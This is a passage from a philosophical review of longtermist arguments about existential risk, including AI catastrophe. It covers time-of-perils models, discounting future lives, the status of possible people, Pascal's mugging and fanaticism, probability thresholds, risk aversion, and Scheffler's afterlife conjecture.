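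Settling other planets would protect humanity from a single asteroid or supervolcano. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A Mars colony would give little protection against an AI system that could take over Earth.

The argument most relevant to AI risk is that superintelligence arrives only once. If people build a superintelligence that shares their aims, they have survived that danger for good. The AI could then help with other dangers, for instance by detecting new pathogens early or checking that countries keep their treaties. Thorstad mentions a version of this argument, in which a single power uses AI to manage every existential risk, but he sets it aside as too complex for his paper, so his case against the time of perils is incomplete on the point that matters most for AI.

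The argument also has weak points. Superintelligence may not arrive in a single event. Each new generation of AI might need to be made safe again, and several competing developers could each get it wrong. AI could also speed up the invention of weapons that nobody has yet imagined. For the risk to fall to 0.01% a century, people would have to solve all these problems and keep them solved.

A system able to keep humanity that safe could also keep a tyrant in power. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses AI to police his subjects and then hands control to an AI that shares his goals, can copy itself and never dies. Such a regime might make extinction very unlikely, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe. It therefore matters who controls the AI, as well as whether people survive its arrival.

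Reducing the present risk can be worth a lot even if the danger probably won't pass. Someone might give a 10% chance that the risk per century will fall from 2% to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%. That person should expect to gain about two centuries from removing a tenth of the present risk, which is about twenty times the gain in Thorstad's simplest model. The arguments above don't show that later centuries will be safe, but they don't seem to justify putting the chance of such a fall far below 10% either.

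### Three mistakes in longtermist calculations

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that three common errors make existential risk reduction look far more valuable than it is.

One error is to confuse the risk over all time with the risk in one century. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, must be a change in humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years. For that chance to be even 1 in 100 million, the risk must average below about 2 in a million per century. Work that makes only the present century safer cannot bring the average that low.

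Expected-value models can also overstate the benefit of removing one danger by ignoring the others that remain. Suppose AI poses a 1% risk of extinction every century and all other dangers together add another 1%. Permanently eliminating the AI risk would lengthen humanity's expected future from about 4,900 years to 9,900, still far short of a million.

The last assumption is that the population will stay as large as the environment allows, though richer societies tend to have fewer children. If the world's population settled at a tenth of the level Greaves and MacAskill assume for Earth, their restricted estimate would be ten times too high.

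Greaves and MacAskill avoid the first error because they multiply a reduction in near-term risk by an expected number of lives. They have more trouble avoiding the second. Their most cautious estimate is 10^14 lives. At 10 billion lives a century, that requires 10,000 centuries on average, which in Thorstad's simplest model means a risk of 0.01% a century. The estimate therefore depends on either a very safe future or a small chance of a much more populous one.

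### Later events that cancel today's effects

The effects of most actions fade, or at least become impossible to predict, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some conditions last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again.

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests this reply by modelling events that could cancel the benefit of preventing extinction. A later catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway. Another intelligent species might also have taken humanity's place, so human extinction would have made less difference in the long run. If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the probability that the benefit lasts t years is e^(−rt).

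Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. For work on existential risk, he deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^−14, or 1 in 50 trillion.

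If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the expected benefit is roughly

2 × 10^−14 × 6 billion / r

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1 in 80 million a year. Tarsney considers that very demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could by itself be higher.

The result changes if people spread to other stars, because the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time if they expand at a constant speed. Tarsney assumes that they expand at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. Work on existential risk then does better than the health programmes if the lasting risk r is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% a century.

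The assumed effect of the money matters just as much. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, half a million times as much as Tarsney assumes. Tarsney also considers a case in which people never leave the Solar System, but it comes to support a hundred times as much well-being as Earth does now. If $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, Tarsney finds that spending on existential risk could still be the better choice in this case, even with cancelling events at a rate of 0.6% a year.

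Nobody knows the right value of r, so Tarsney argues that a decision-maker should average over the possible values. The most stable futures then account for most of the expected value. If people spread to other stars and r is one in a million a year, the work on existential risk is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes. Even a one-in-a-million chance that those conditions hold would give the work 47 times the expected value of the health programmes.

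Tarsney therefore concludes that longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value however small the probabilities are, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits. Some decision theorists reject acting on such chances.

### Discounting lives because they come later

Pure time preference would reduce the value of future lives even if survival were certain. At 3% a year, a life t years away counts for 1/1.03^t of a life today, or about 1 in 2.6 million for a life 500 years away. The whole future of a constant population is then worth about as much as 33 years of life for everyone alive today, so removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about four months of life for everyone alive today.

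There are good reasons to discount money and benefits that may never arrive. Money can earn interest, and an extra dollar matters less to people who are richer. But a later date does not in itself make a death less bad. Suppose a company buries poison that will leak in 500 years and kill a million people. If we discount deaths at 3% a year, this is less bad than killing one person today. By the same rule, someone in 1526 should have considered the death of one neighbour worse than the deaths of a million people today.

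The idea that people may care more about those close to them could justify favouring one's children over strangers in the distant future, but not a fixed yearly discount. Love and loyalty give us hardly any more reason to favour people born 500 years from now over people born 1,000 years from now, yet a 3% yearly discount would give the later group less than a millionth of the weight.

Another defence of discounting is that without it, morality could require people alive today to sacrifice almost everything for the future. That is a reason to limit how much morality can require of anyone, but it doesn't show that later deaths matter less, just as a limit on what people must give to famine relief wouldn't show that famine victims matter less.

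Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism may not need pure time preference, because the risk of extinction already makes future benefits uncertain. Humanity has a 33% chance of still existing in 500 years if that risk is 20% a century, but a 90% chance if it is 2%. People who think the risk is small therefore can't use it to justify much discounting over that period.

### Whether possible people count

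All these calculations treat a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. On a person-affecting view, this is a mistake, because someone who dies loses the rest of their life, but nobody loses anything when a person is never conceived. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed and would ruin much of what they cared about, but it would not harm the trillions of people who would never be born.

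This view fits many ordinary judgements, such as that a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have children. Few people would think it better to conceive two happy children than to save one child from drowning, and that judgement would be hard to explain if possible lives counted fully.

Longtermists can reply that almost everyone agrees it would be wrong to create a child who would know nothing but pain, even though that child doesn't exist yet. If a child's future misery is a reason not to create them, it seems that a child's future happiness should be a reason to create them. A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that the miserable child would have a complaint, while a happy child who was never conceived would not.

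That answer is awkward because any long future will contain some miserable lives. If they count against the future and happy lives count for nothing, it would be better for humanity to die out, at least once everyone now alive has lived out their life. A defender can avoid this by saying that happy lives offset miserable ones but give us no reason to create anyone. The defender then has to explain why a good life can outweigh a bad one but is worth nothing on its own.

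Another difficulty is that large policies change which people are born, by changing who meets whom and when they have children. If one generation ruins the climate, most of the people who live with the result would not have existed otherwise. As long as their lives are worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that none of them is worse off. Most people find this hard to accept. They could instead adopt a looser view that counts the well-being of whoever will exist but doesn't count a larger population as an improvement.

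The looser view removes most of the longtermist case for preventing extinction but leaves a reason to prevent a permanent AI dictatorship. Greaves and MacAskill point out that such a regime might rule an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasts. Those people would exist, and their lives would go badly.

The replies show that the person-affecting view has drawbacks, but they don't prove that a possible life is worth as much as an actual one. Someone unsure about this might give possible lives 1% of full weight. On the restricted estimate, $100 of AI work would still do as much good as saving one life, forty times as much as the same money spent on bednets. The dispute about possible people matters most if the future is short, as it would be if the risk stayed at 2% a century. The benefit to future people would then drop to 0.005 lives, a fifth of what bednets achieve.

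### A better future as well as a longer one

Humanity could survive and still waste most of its potential. The expected value of the future is roughly the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. Some longtermists therefore think improving the future matters at least as much as ensuring survival.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 2% and a surviving civilisation would be half as good as it could be. Removing that risk entirely would gain 2% of 50%, or 1% of the best possible value. Raising the quality of the surviving future from 50% to 60% would gain almost 10%. The smaller someone thinks the risk of extinction is, the more of the possible gain comes from making the future better.

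Lasting improvements may be much harder to achieve than preventing extinction, however. Extinction is permanent, while later generations can abandon the values and institutions they inherit, and people disagree far more about what a good future looks like than about whether extinction would be bad. AI could make institutions, good or bad, last much longer than they have in the past. If so, people who expect to survive the arrival of AI still have a strong reason to care how it goes, because the early rules governing AI might be very hard to change later.

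## Decision theory: when a probability is too small to act on

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may have almost no chance of preventing it. Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which start from a risk of 0.1%, give $1 billion of good work a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) scales this down to one donor, whose gift of $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting it.

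Even if the risk were higher, the donor would still be very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. The $10,000 removes one ten-millionth of whatever risk there is, so at a risk of 2% the chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 500 million. If catastrophe were otherwise certain, the chance would still be only 1 in 10 million.

People who say that AI is too unlikely to kill everyone to be worth worrying about are talking about the risk, while people who say that their donation won't matter are talking about their influence on it. When critics accuse longtermists of chasing tiny probabilities, they usually mean the chance of influencing the outcome, sometimes combined with a small chance that the future is astronomically large. They are rarely objecting to the 2% risk itself, though many people who argue about "small probabilities" switch between the two.

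### Pascal's mugging

The standard story about tiny probabilities comes from a 2009 paper by Bostrom, who built on informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises in return to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. But if he thinks there is even a 1 in 10^15 chance that the promise is true, paying gains him 1,000 happy days on average, which is worth far more than ten livres.

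If Pascal's probability is lower than that, the mugger can promise more. Pascal could refuse by giving the promise a probability of exactly zero, but under the usual rule for learning from evidence, a probability of zero can never rise. He would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after repeated visits to the magical realm.

Kosonen also retells a version by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, in which a stranger in a pub claims that buying him a £2 pint will keep a brewery open and that the brewery is developing a vaccine that will save humanity. Someone who maximises expected value can reasonably reply that the £2 would probably do more for humanity's survival if it went to an organisation that works on the problem. But they are still choosing between actions that are very unlikely to save humanity.

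In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that for any certain, modest good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than that good. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is a fanatic in this sense.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Most people want to reject fanaticism, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this is hard. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. That seems a very good trade. The devil then offers another swap, again for ten times the years at a probability 0.1% lower.

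| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 3,910 | 10^3,910 | about 2% |
| 23,014 | 10^23,014 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the person has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

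Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles must be what they call reckless or timid, or else non-transitive. On a reckless ranking, the whole chain of trades is worth taking, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid ranking, at least one trade is not worth taking, however much the prize grows and however little the probability falls. A non-transitive ranking violates the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

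A timid person has to explain why they refuse the trade, and the most natural explanation is that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more years or lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas think this leads to absurd choices. Suppose one coin toss gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close to the limit, the extra second of misery can outweigh the extra happy years, making the first toss the better choice.

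A limit on value also makes the value of present choices depend on distant events. If the universe already contains enough happiness to be close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. It seems wrong that the importance of helping them depends on how well things went long ago in other galaxies.

A timid theory can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that their records hide a terrible past. If the past was as good as the records suggest, the world is near the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds very little. If the records are false, there is plenty of room for improvement. A person who believes in the limit may then prefer to help a few people in the unlikely case that the records are false.

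Recklessness has serious problems too. If value has no upper limit, a gamble can be better than every prize it offers. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, but every possible prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore trade any prize they won for another chance at the same gamble, even though the new chance is no better than the one they started with.

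Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which our descendants are nearly certain that nobody can ever produce infinite value. They could spend their resources on an excellent society, but if they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to produce infinite value, even as the evidence against it grew.

Someone who denies transitivity can like every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But this person could pay a small fee for each swap, then pay once more to get the first ticket back, and end up where they started with less money. Beckstead and Thomas aren't drawn to denying transitivity and leave most of that debate to others, though they think their argument makes the view somewhat more credible.

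Despite the paradox, a person can refuse to pay the mugger and still take a 2% risk completely seriously. There are about 19,000 trades between a chance of 2% and a chance of 1 in 10 billion. A timid person can stop at any of them, though they will have trouble explaining why they stopped there and not one trade earlier.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad option. Harris's *Summary* of one such argument describes a choice between two charities for a gift of £1,500. One distributes mosquito nets and will very probably save a life. The other wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic prefers the second charity if its expected value is higher.

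Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting this verdict has worse implications than accepting it. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They also have to either inconsistently rank some pairs of gambles that have the same structure or let absurdly small differences in probability decide the ranking. Their rankings will depend on remote events that no present choice can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. And they will often refuse to rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

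The last problem is awkward for people who reject fanaticism because it seems irrational. If someone knows they would prefer a gamble after learning more, whatever they learned, it is odd for them to reject it merely because they haven't learned it yet.

These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but not that a fanatic would act well in practice. A fanatic must still assign probabilities to outlandish stories, and small errors in those probabilities could determine what the fanatic does. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that intuition may also be unreliable here, because nobody can picture 10^50,000 years and anyone offered such a prize in real life would suspect a trick.

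Being unsure about fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose someone doesn't know which theory of value is correct and treats this like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that if this person gives any credence to a reckless theory, and never prefers an option that all their theories rank lower, their own preferences must be reckless. An unlimited value multiplied by a small weight is still unlimited. The person can avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most likely, but then a theory with 49% of their credence might have no effect on their choices.

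### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A more direct answer to the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and others later suggested thresholds. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people don't worry about that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, because he thought nobody would worry about that difference.

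Two contemporary philosophers have revived the idea. Smith argued in 2014 that rational people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but don't have to. Monton argued in 2019 that they should ignore them, though he lets each person choose the threshold within reason. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that won't happen.

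A 2% chance of catastrophe is far above all these thresholds, and so is the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume. But the comparison depends on how one describes the risk, because any risk can be divided into parts small enough to fall below a threshold. Kosonen points out that "extinction from an asteroid this century" might be above a threshold even though "extinction from an asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055" is far below it.

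A 2% risk of AI catastrophe spread evenly over 30 years is about 1 in 540,000 a day, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. A person who ignored the daily risk every morning would end up ignoring the whole 2%. Buffon's own example has the same problem, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day adds up to about 3.6% over a year, which would give a man good reason to see a doctor.

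Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks a choice's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome into several less probable ones no longer affects what gets ignored, because they stay next to each other in the ranking.

Kosonen argues that tail discounting doesn't weaken the case for preventing extinction. Near-term extinction would be among the worst outcomes, which the method ignores, only if there were almost no chance of anything as bad or worse. But she doesn't think it very unlikely that the future will contain so much human and animal suffering that it would be worse than extinction. If she is right, extinction sits somewhere in the middle of the ranking and counts in full. Even a tiny reduction in its probability then counts too, because the method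 ignores extreme outcomes, not small effects.

Any threshold still causes strange behaviour near it. With tail discounting, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a person will refuse every gamble at that probability but can accept an extreme one at 1.1 in 100,000. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold could exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

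Ignoring small probabilities could also weaken longtermism by shrinking the expected size of the future, since the largest estimates rely on space settlement and digital minds, which may be improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen replies that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on those estimates. On her figures, $10,000 spent on bednets saves 2.5 lives. If the same amount spent on AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, it saves more lives in expectation when the expected number of future people is above 25 billion. At a population of 11 billion, humanity would need to survive only about 265 more years in expectation, which corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of 0.38%. The comparison still depends on an assumption about what $1 billion of safety work can achieve, and it counts possible people as much as actual ones.

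### When many people act together

The most natural way to use a probability threshold against longtermism is to apply it to one's own influence. A donor considers three possibilities: the catastrophe happens whatever they do, it doesn't happen whatever they do, or their gift determines whether it happens. The last has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, which is below the threshold, so the donor ignores it and buys bednets.

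Kosonen shows that a rule of this kind can pick the clearly worse of two options. Suppose the threshold is just above 2% and humanity has a billion years left on Earth. Two space programmes could extend that:

| | 3% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 billion years | 5 billion years | 5 billion years | 1 billion years |
| Programme 2 | 2 billion years | 2 billion years | 5 billion years | 1 billion years |

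Programme 1 is at least as good as Programme 2 in every case and better in one. But someone who compares each programme with doing nothing, and groups together the cases with equal gains, will ignore a 2% chance of reaching 5 billion years under Programme 1 and only a 1% chance under Programme 2. They therefore value Programme 1 at 1.03 billion years and Programme 2 at 1.04 billion, and choose the worse one. Some other way of dividing up the cases might avoid this, but Kosonen finds none that isn't arbitrary.

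The more serious problem arises when many people follow the rule. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has only a tiny chance of success and costs a little to use. If there are 100,000 operators, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, and they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If they all use Buffon's threshold, each ignores their own chance, so nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

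Monton and Smith accept that one person should consider similar choices together, so someone who faces the same small risk every day can't ignore it each time. Kosonen extends this to choices made by different people. An individual would ask whether everyone working on the problem together has a non-negligible chance of solving it. For AI safety the answer is probably yes, because $1 billion of work is supposed to have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and the whole field can spend many times that.

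This reasoning does not support paying Pascal's mugger. His offer is improbable because his story is far-fetched, and since he either has magical powers or doesn't, a million people paying him would not raise the chance that any of them receives the happy days. One donor to safety research has a small chance of making the difference because the work is large and many people share it, but a million donations pay for more research, and their chances add up.

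A commenter under a *Summary* of Kosonen's argument asks why anyone should care about this collective probability. The commenter accepts that it would be bad if everybody ignored their own small influence, but argues that a donor can choose only their own donation, not what everybody does.

Kosonen offers several possible reasons for a person to consider what people can do together. Groups may have reasons to act that their members inherit. A contribution can help bring about a result even if the result would have happened without it. A person's choice may be evidence of what similar people will choose. All of these are controversial, and someone who judges acts only by their own effects can reject the first two. But that person has a simpler option, which is to multiply the small chance by the size of the benefit instead of ignoring it. Kosonen therefore thinks the threshold fails as an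 objection to longtermism either way. If people should consider what they can do together, AI safety passes the threshold. Otherwise, thresholds lead to disasters like the asteroid, and nobody should use them.

### Votes and seat belts

People often act on chances far below Buffon's threshold. Shulman and Thornley's comparison with car accidents implies that an American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident each decade, or about 1 in 3.7 million each day. Wearing a seat belt today therefore improves a passenger's chance of surviving the day by roughly one in several million. Most people wear one anyway, and few would accept the small size of that benefit as an argument against seat belt laws.

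Francis's *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper says that a car might kill you on the way to the shops, but it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper. People go because the benefit of shopping outweighs the risk, but the risk still counts, so they look before they cross the road.

Seat belts only partly resemble AI safety, because a seat-belt law saves a fairly predictable number of lives each year. The usual argument for maximising expected value relies on this kind of predictability, because over many independent gambles the average result will probably be close to the expected one. A government that funded 100 unrelated programmes, each with a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, couldn't use this argument to defend them, because it would still have about a 90% chance of preventing none.

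An election is a closer comparison, because a single result affects everyone and each voter has very little influence on it. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is $1,000 across the population, which easily justifies an hour of the voter's time. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would treat the chance of deciding the election as zero and so ignore this benefit.

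This shows that voting can be worthwhile for its small chance of deciding an election, but many people vote out of duty, habit or party loyalty, and would vote even in a district where the result was never in doubt. Voters can also use past elections to judge how close the next one is likely to be. A donor to AI safety has no such record, so the 1 in 10 billion estimate is much less certain than the chance of casting a decisive vote.

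### Risk aversion

Perhaps the trouble lies in treating a gamble as equal to its average. A risk-averse person prefers saving 10 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 9 or 11. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, such a person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. If the worse outcome has value b, and the better one has value g and probability p, the gamble is worth

b + r(p) × (g − b)

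where r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p the result is the ordinary expected value. With r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse.

For a risk of a few per cent, this risk aversion makes prevention more valuable. If survival is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, raising the chance of survival from 98% to 99% adds 1 to the expected value. The risk-averse person's valuation rises from 96.04 to 98.01, a gain of almost 2, so they should be willing to give up nearly twice as much for that percentage point as someone who goes by expected value.

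The value of a gift to AI safety depends on what the donor is risk-averse about. If they want to avoid bad outcomes for the world, the gift again becomes almost twice as valuable. If they want to avoid having made no difference, they apply r to their own 1 in 10 billion chance and get 1 in 10^20, which makes the gift practically worthless. An altruist would find the second attitude hard to defend, since the people at risk have no reason to care who saves them.

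Risk aversion can also count against survival. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, cites Buchak and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew as showing that Buchak's theory can lead to longtermist conclusions. Pettigrew's conclusion, which most longtermists would not welcome, is that a sufficiently risk-averse person who cares about the total well-being of all future people may have reason to want humanity to go extinct sooner, because a long future could be full of misery.

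Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a long, happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a long, miserable one worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40, so a risk-neutral person wants humanity to survive. For a risk-averse person with r(p) = p², survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is slightly worse than extinction. If the chance of a miserable future falls to 20%, survival is worth 28 to the same person, which is better than extinction.

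A risk-averse longtermist has to decide how likely a terrible future is before deciding whether to prevent extinction. That question matters much less to anyone who counts mainly people alive today, because for them extinction means 8 billion deaths, and risk aversion gives more weight to a 2% chance of that.

### Governments, donors and workers

The table compares three thresholds with different decision-makers' chances of preventing a catastrophe. The first row is Shulman and Thornley's package, which also covers pandemics and nuclear war. The other rows use Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, and the career row is based on 40 years of work worth $100,000 a year.

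| Decision | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion government package | 1 in 1,000 | counts | counts | counts |
| $1 billion AI safety programme | 1 in 100,000 | ignored | counts | counts |
| One career in AI safety | 1 in 25 million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| $10,000 donation | 1 in 10 billion | ignored | ignored | counts |

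A government that faces a risk of a few per cent and can remove a tenth of a percentage point is dealing with ordinary small probabilities. The benefit to its living citizens is large enough to justify acting without fanaticism. Buffon's threshold would exclude a $1 billion programme with a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, but it would also let a legislature reject the whole $400 billion package by voting on it in 400 such parts. A government should worry more about whether the estimated effect is real.

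The objections about tiny influence do apply to a single donor or worker. Under Monton's threshold, even a five-cent donation to AI safety has a large enough chance of making a difference to count, but someone who accepts Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold and considers only their own effect can reasonably choose bednets. The donor's gamble isn't much like the mugging, though, because the good it does on average is ordinary for $10,000. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 8 billion people saves 0.8 lives on average. Bednets would save 2.5 lives for the same money, so AI safety does more good only if the donor thinks the money is more effective than this estimate or gives some weight to people who don't exist yet.

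Fanaticism becomes a serious worry when the case for acting depends entirely on the size of the future. For example, a measure might have a 1 in 10^20 chance of working, and the only reason to fund it might be that 10^24 lives could follow. Someone can refuse to fund that measure and still pay to reduce a 2% risk.

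## Thought experiments about what happens after one's own death

The person in the opening example who has 8 years left will die before most of the 30 dangerous years have passed. An AI catastrophe in year 20 would not shorten their life, so they might conclude that it doesn't concern them. If it does concern them, it must be because they care about something that will outlast them.

### An asteroid and an infertile world

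Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects most people to be dismayed, even though they won't experience it, and doubts that many would weigh the end of joy against the end of torture before deciding whether to be upset. The event itself must matter to them, and not only their present distress, because otherwise they would have nothing to be distressed about.

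The news would also change what seemed worth doing. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Any project with either feature could come to seem pointless, including much of science, politics and building. Cancer researchers happily work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, but their work would be pointless if everyone else died soon after them. People would probably also be less eager to have children who would die within a month of their parents.

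Since the asteroid kills the reader's family and friends, horror at their deaths could explain the whole reaction. Scheffler removes this explanation with a second case, from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*. In it, all humans have become infertile, and no one has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live out a normal life, but no one else will be born, so humanity will end with the youngest generation.

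James describes a world of apathy and despair, in which people lose interest even in sex. Scheffler finds the core of this plausible. He uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in a world like James's would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. He thinks some things, such as relief from severe pain, would still matter, and he expects friendship to remain important.

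Scheffler doubts two simpler explanations of why the infertile world would be depressing. The first is that people had expected humanity to continue, so a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would be fine. He thinks such a generation would more likely lack confidence in its activities from the start. The second is that the youngest people would merely dread an old age with nobody to look after them. He does not believe that they would face the end of humanity calmly if they had robot carers.

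### Dependence without self-interest

Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. They would treat universal infertility as one, although the only difference is that nobody would replace the people who die. Scheffler infers that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because our ability to find life worthwhile depends more on humanity's future than on our own. He takes this to show that people are less independent than they thought, not that they are more altruistic. He doesn't claim that they generally work harder to save humanity than to save themselves.

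People might sometimes act on this preference too. Scheffler imagines choosing between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose the first without hesitation.

What matters to us depends on humanity's survival in a way that is more than causal. Nothing would matter to us without oxygen either, but few people care about oxygen for its own sake. The end of humanity would seem to be a reason for other things to stop mattering. Scheffler tests this by imagining a drug that makes people in a doomed world falsely believe that humanity has a future. The drug would restore their enthusiasm, but if we considered taking it beforehand, we would think that enthusiasm mistaken. We seem to assume that our activities need both our belief that humanity has a future and the truth of that belief.

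If only people's confidence in humanity's survival counts, a cancer researcher who is 98% sure that humanity will continue has lost almost nothing. But if actual survival counts, a 2% risk of extinction is a 2% chance that much of the researcher's work will turn out to have been for nothing, and that chance is worth reducing. Extinction is certain in both of Scheffler's cases, so neither shows how people would respond to a small risk.

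Gustafsson and Kosonen note that Scheffler's argument could make the far future important to a person's own well-being even without life extension. If my life goes better when humanity continues, that would suggest I should protect humanity for my own sake. But they also note that Scheffler denies that future generations give us reasons of this kind. In his 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, he says we have an interest in the survival of future people partly because they already matter to us. A child's death would ruin a parent's life, but parents don't protect their children mainly to keep their own lives from being ruined.

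The argument also doesn't require humanity to last forever. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will end in billions of years. The joke works because hardly anyone feels this way. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite period after their deaths, but he isn't sure they have a reason for setting the limit there. He suspects they just don't know how to think about billions of years. His cases therefore support concern about the next few centuries far better than concern about trillions of lives in the distant future.

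### Would life still be worth living?

Scheffler republished the lectures in a 2013 book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with comments by four philosophers. According to a review of the book, one of them, Susan Wolf, thinks that people facing extinction would be shaken at first but should eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. She sees no reason why an end in 80 years should make Alvy's homework pointless if an end in billions of years doesn't.

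Wolf mainly asks how people should react, while Scheffler mainly predicts how they would. In the lectures, Scheffler already allows that people might be wrong to lose confidence in some activities, such as scholarship, but he finds this implausible for cancer research. That seems right. Wolf's reply works for activities that are worthwhile at the time, such as helping each other, which might matter even more in an infertile world, but it doesn't work for projects that need a future to succeed.

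In *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, Gray (2017) likewise argues that value and meaning could survive both scenarios. But people can have enough worthwhile projects to fill their lives and still have good reason to mourn the end of humanity. They need only regret extinction to want to prevent it, so the case for prevention doesn't depend on James's prediction of despair.

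Harry Frankfurt suggests that people would go on enjoying whatever they value for its own sake, and that natural selection may explain why they want humanity to continue. Scheffler replies in his lectures that an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love. Frankfurt's point about what people would enjoy is harder to answer because it concerns a prediction that nobody has tested.

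Seana Shiffrin accepts the afterlife conjecture but explains it differently. According to a blogger's notes on her comment, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2014), she thinks the greatest loss is the human practice of valuing things, rather than any particular valuable projects. This would explain why people might want humanity to continue even if later generations abandoned everything their ancestors built. Similarly, Scheffler says in his lectures that he hopes future people will share his most important values, but he thinks humanity's survival matters even if they don't.

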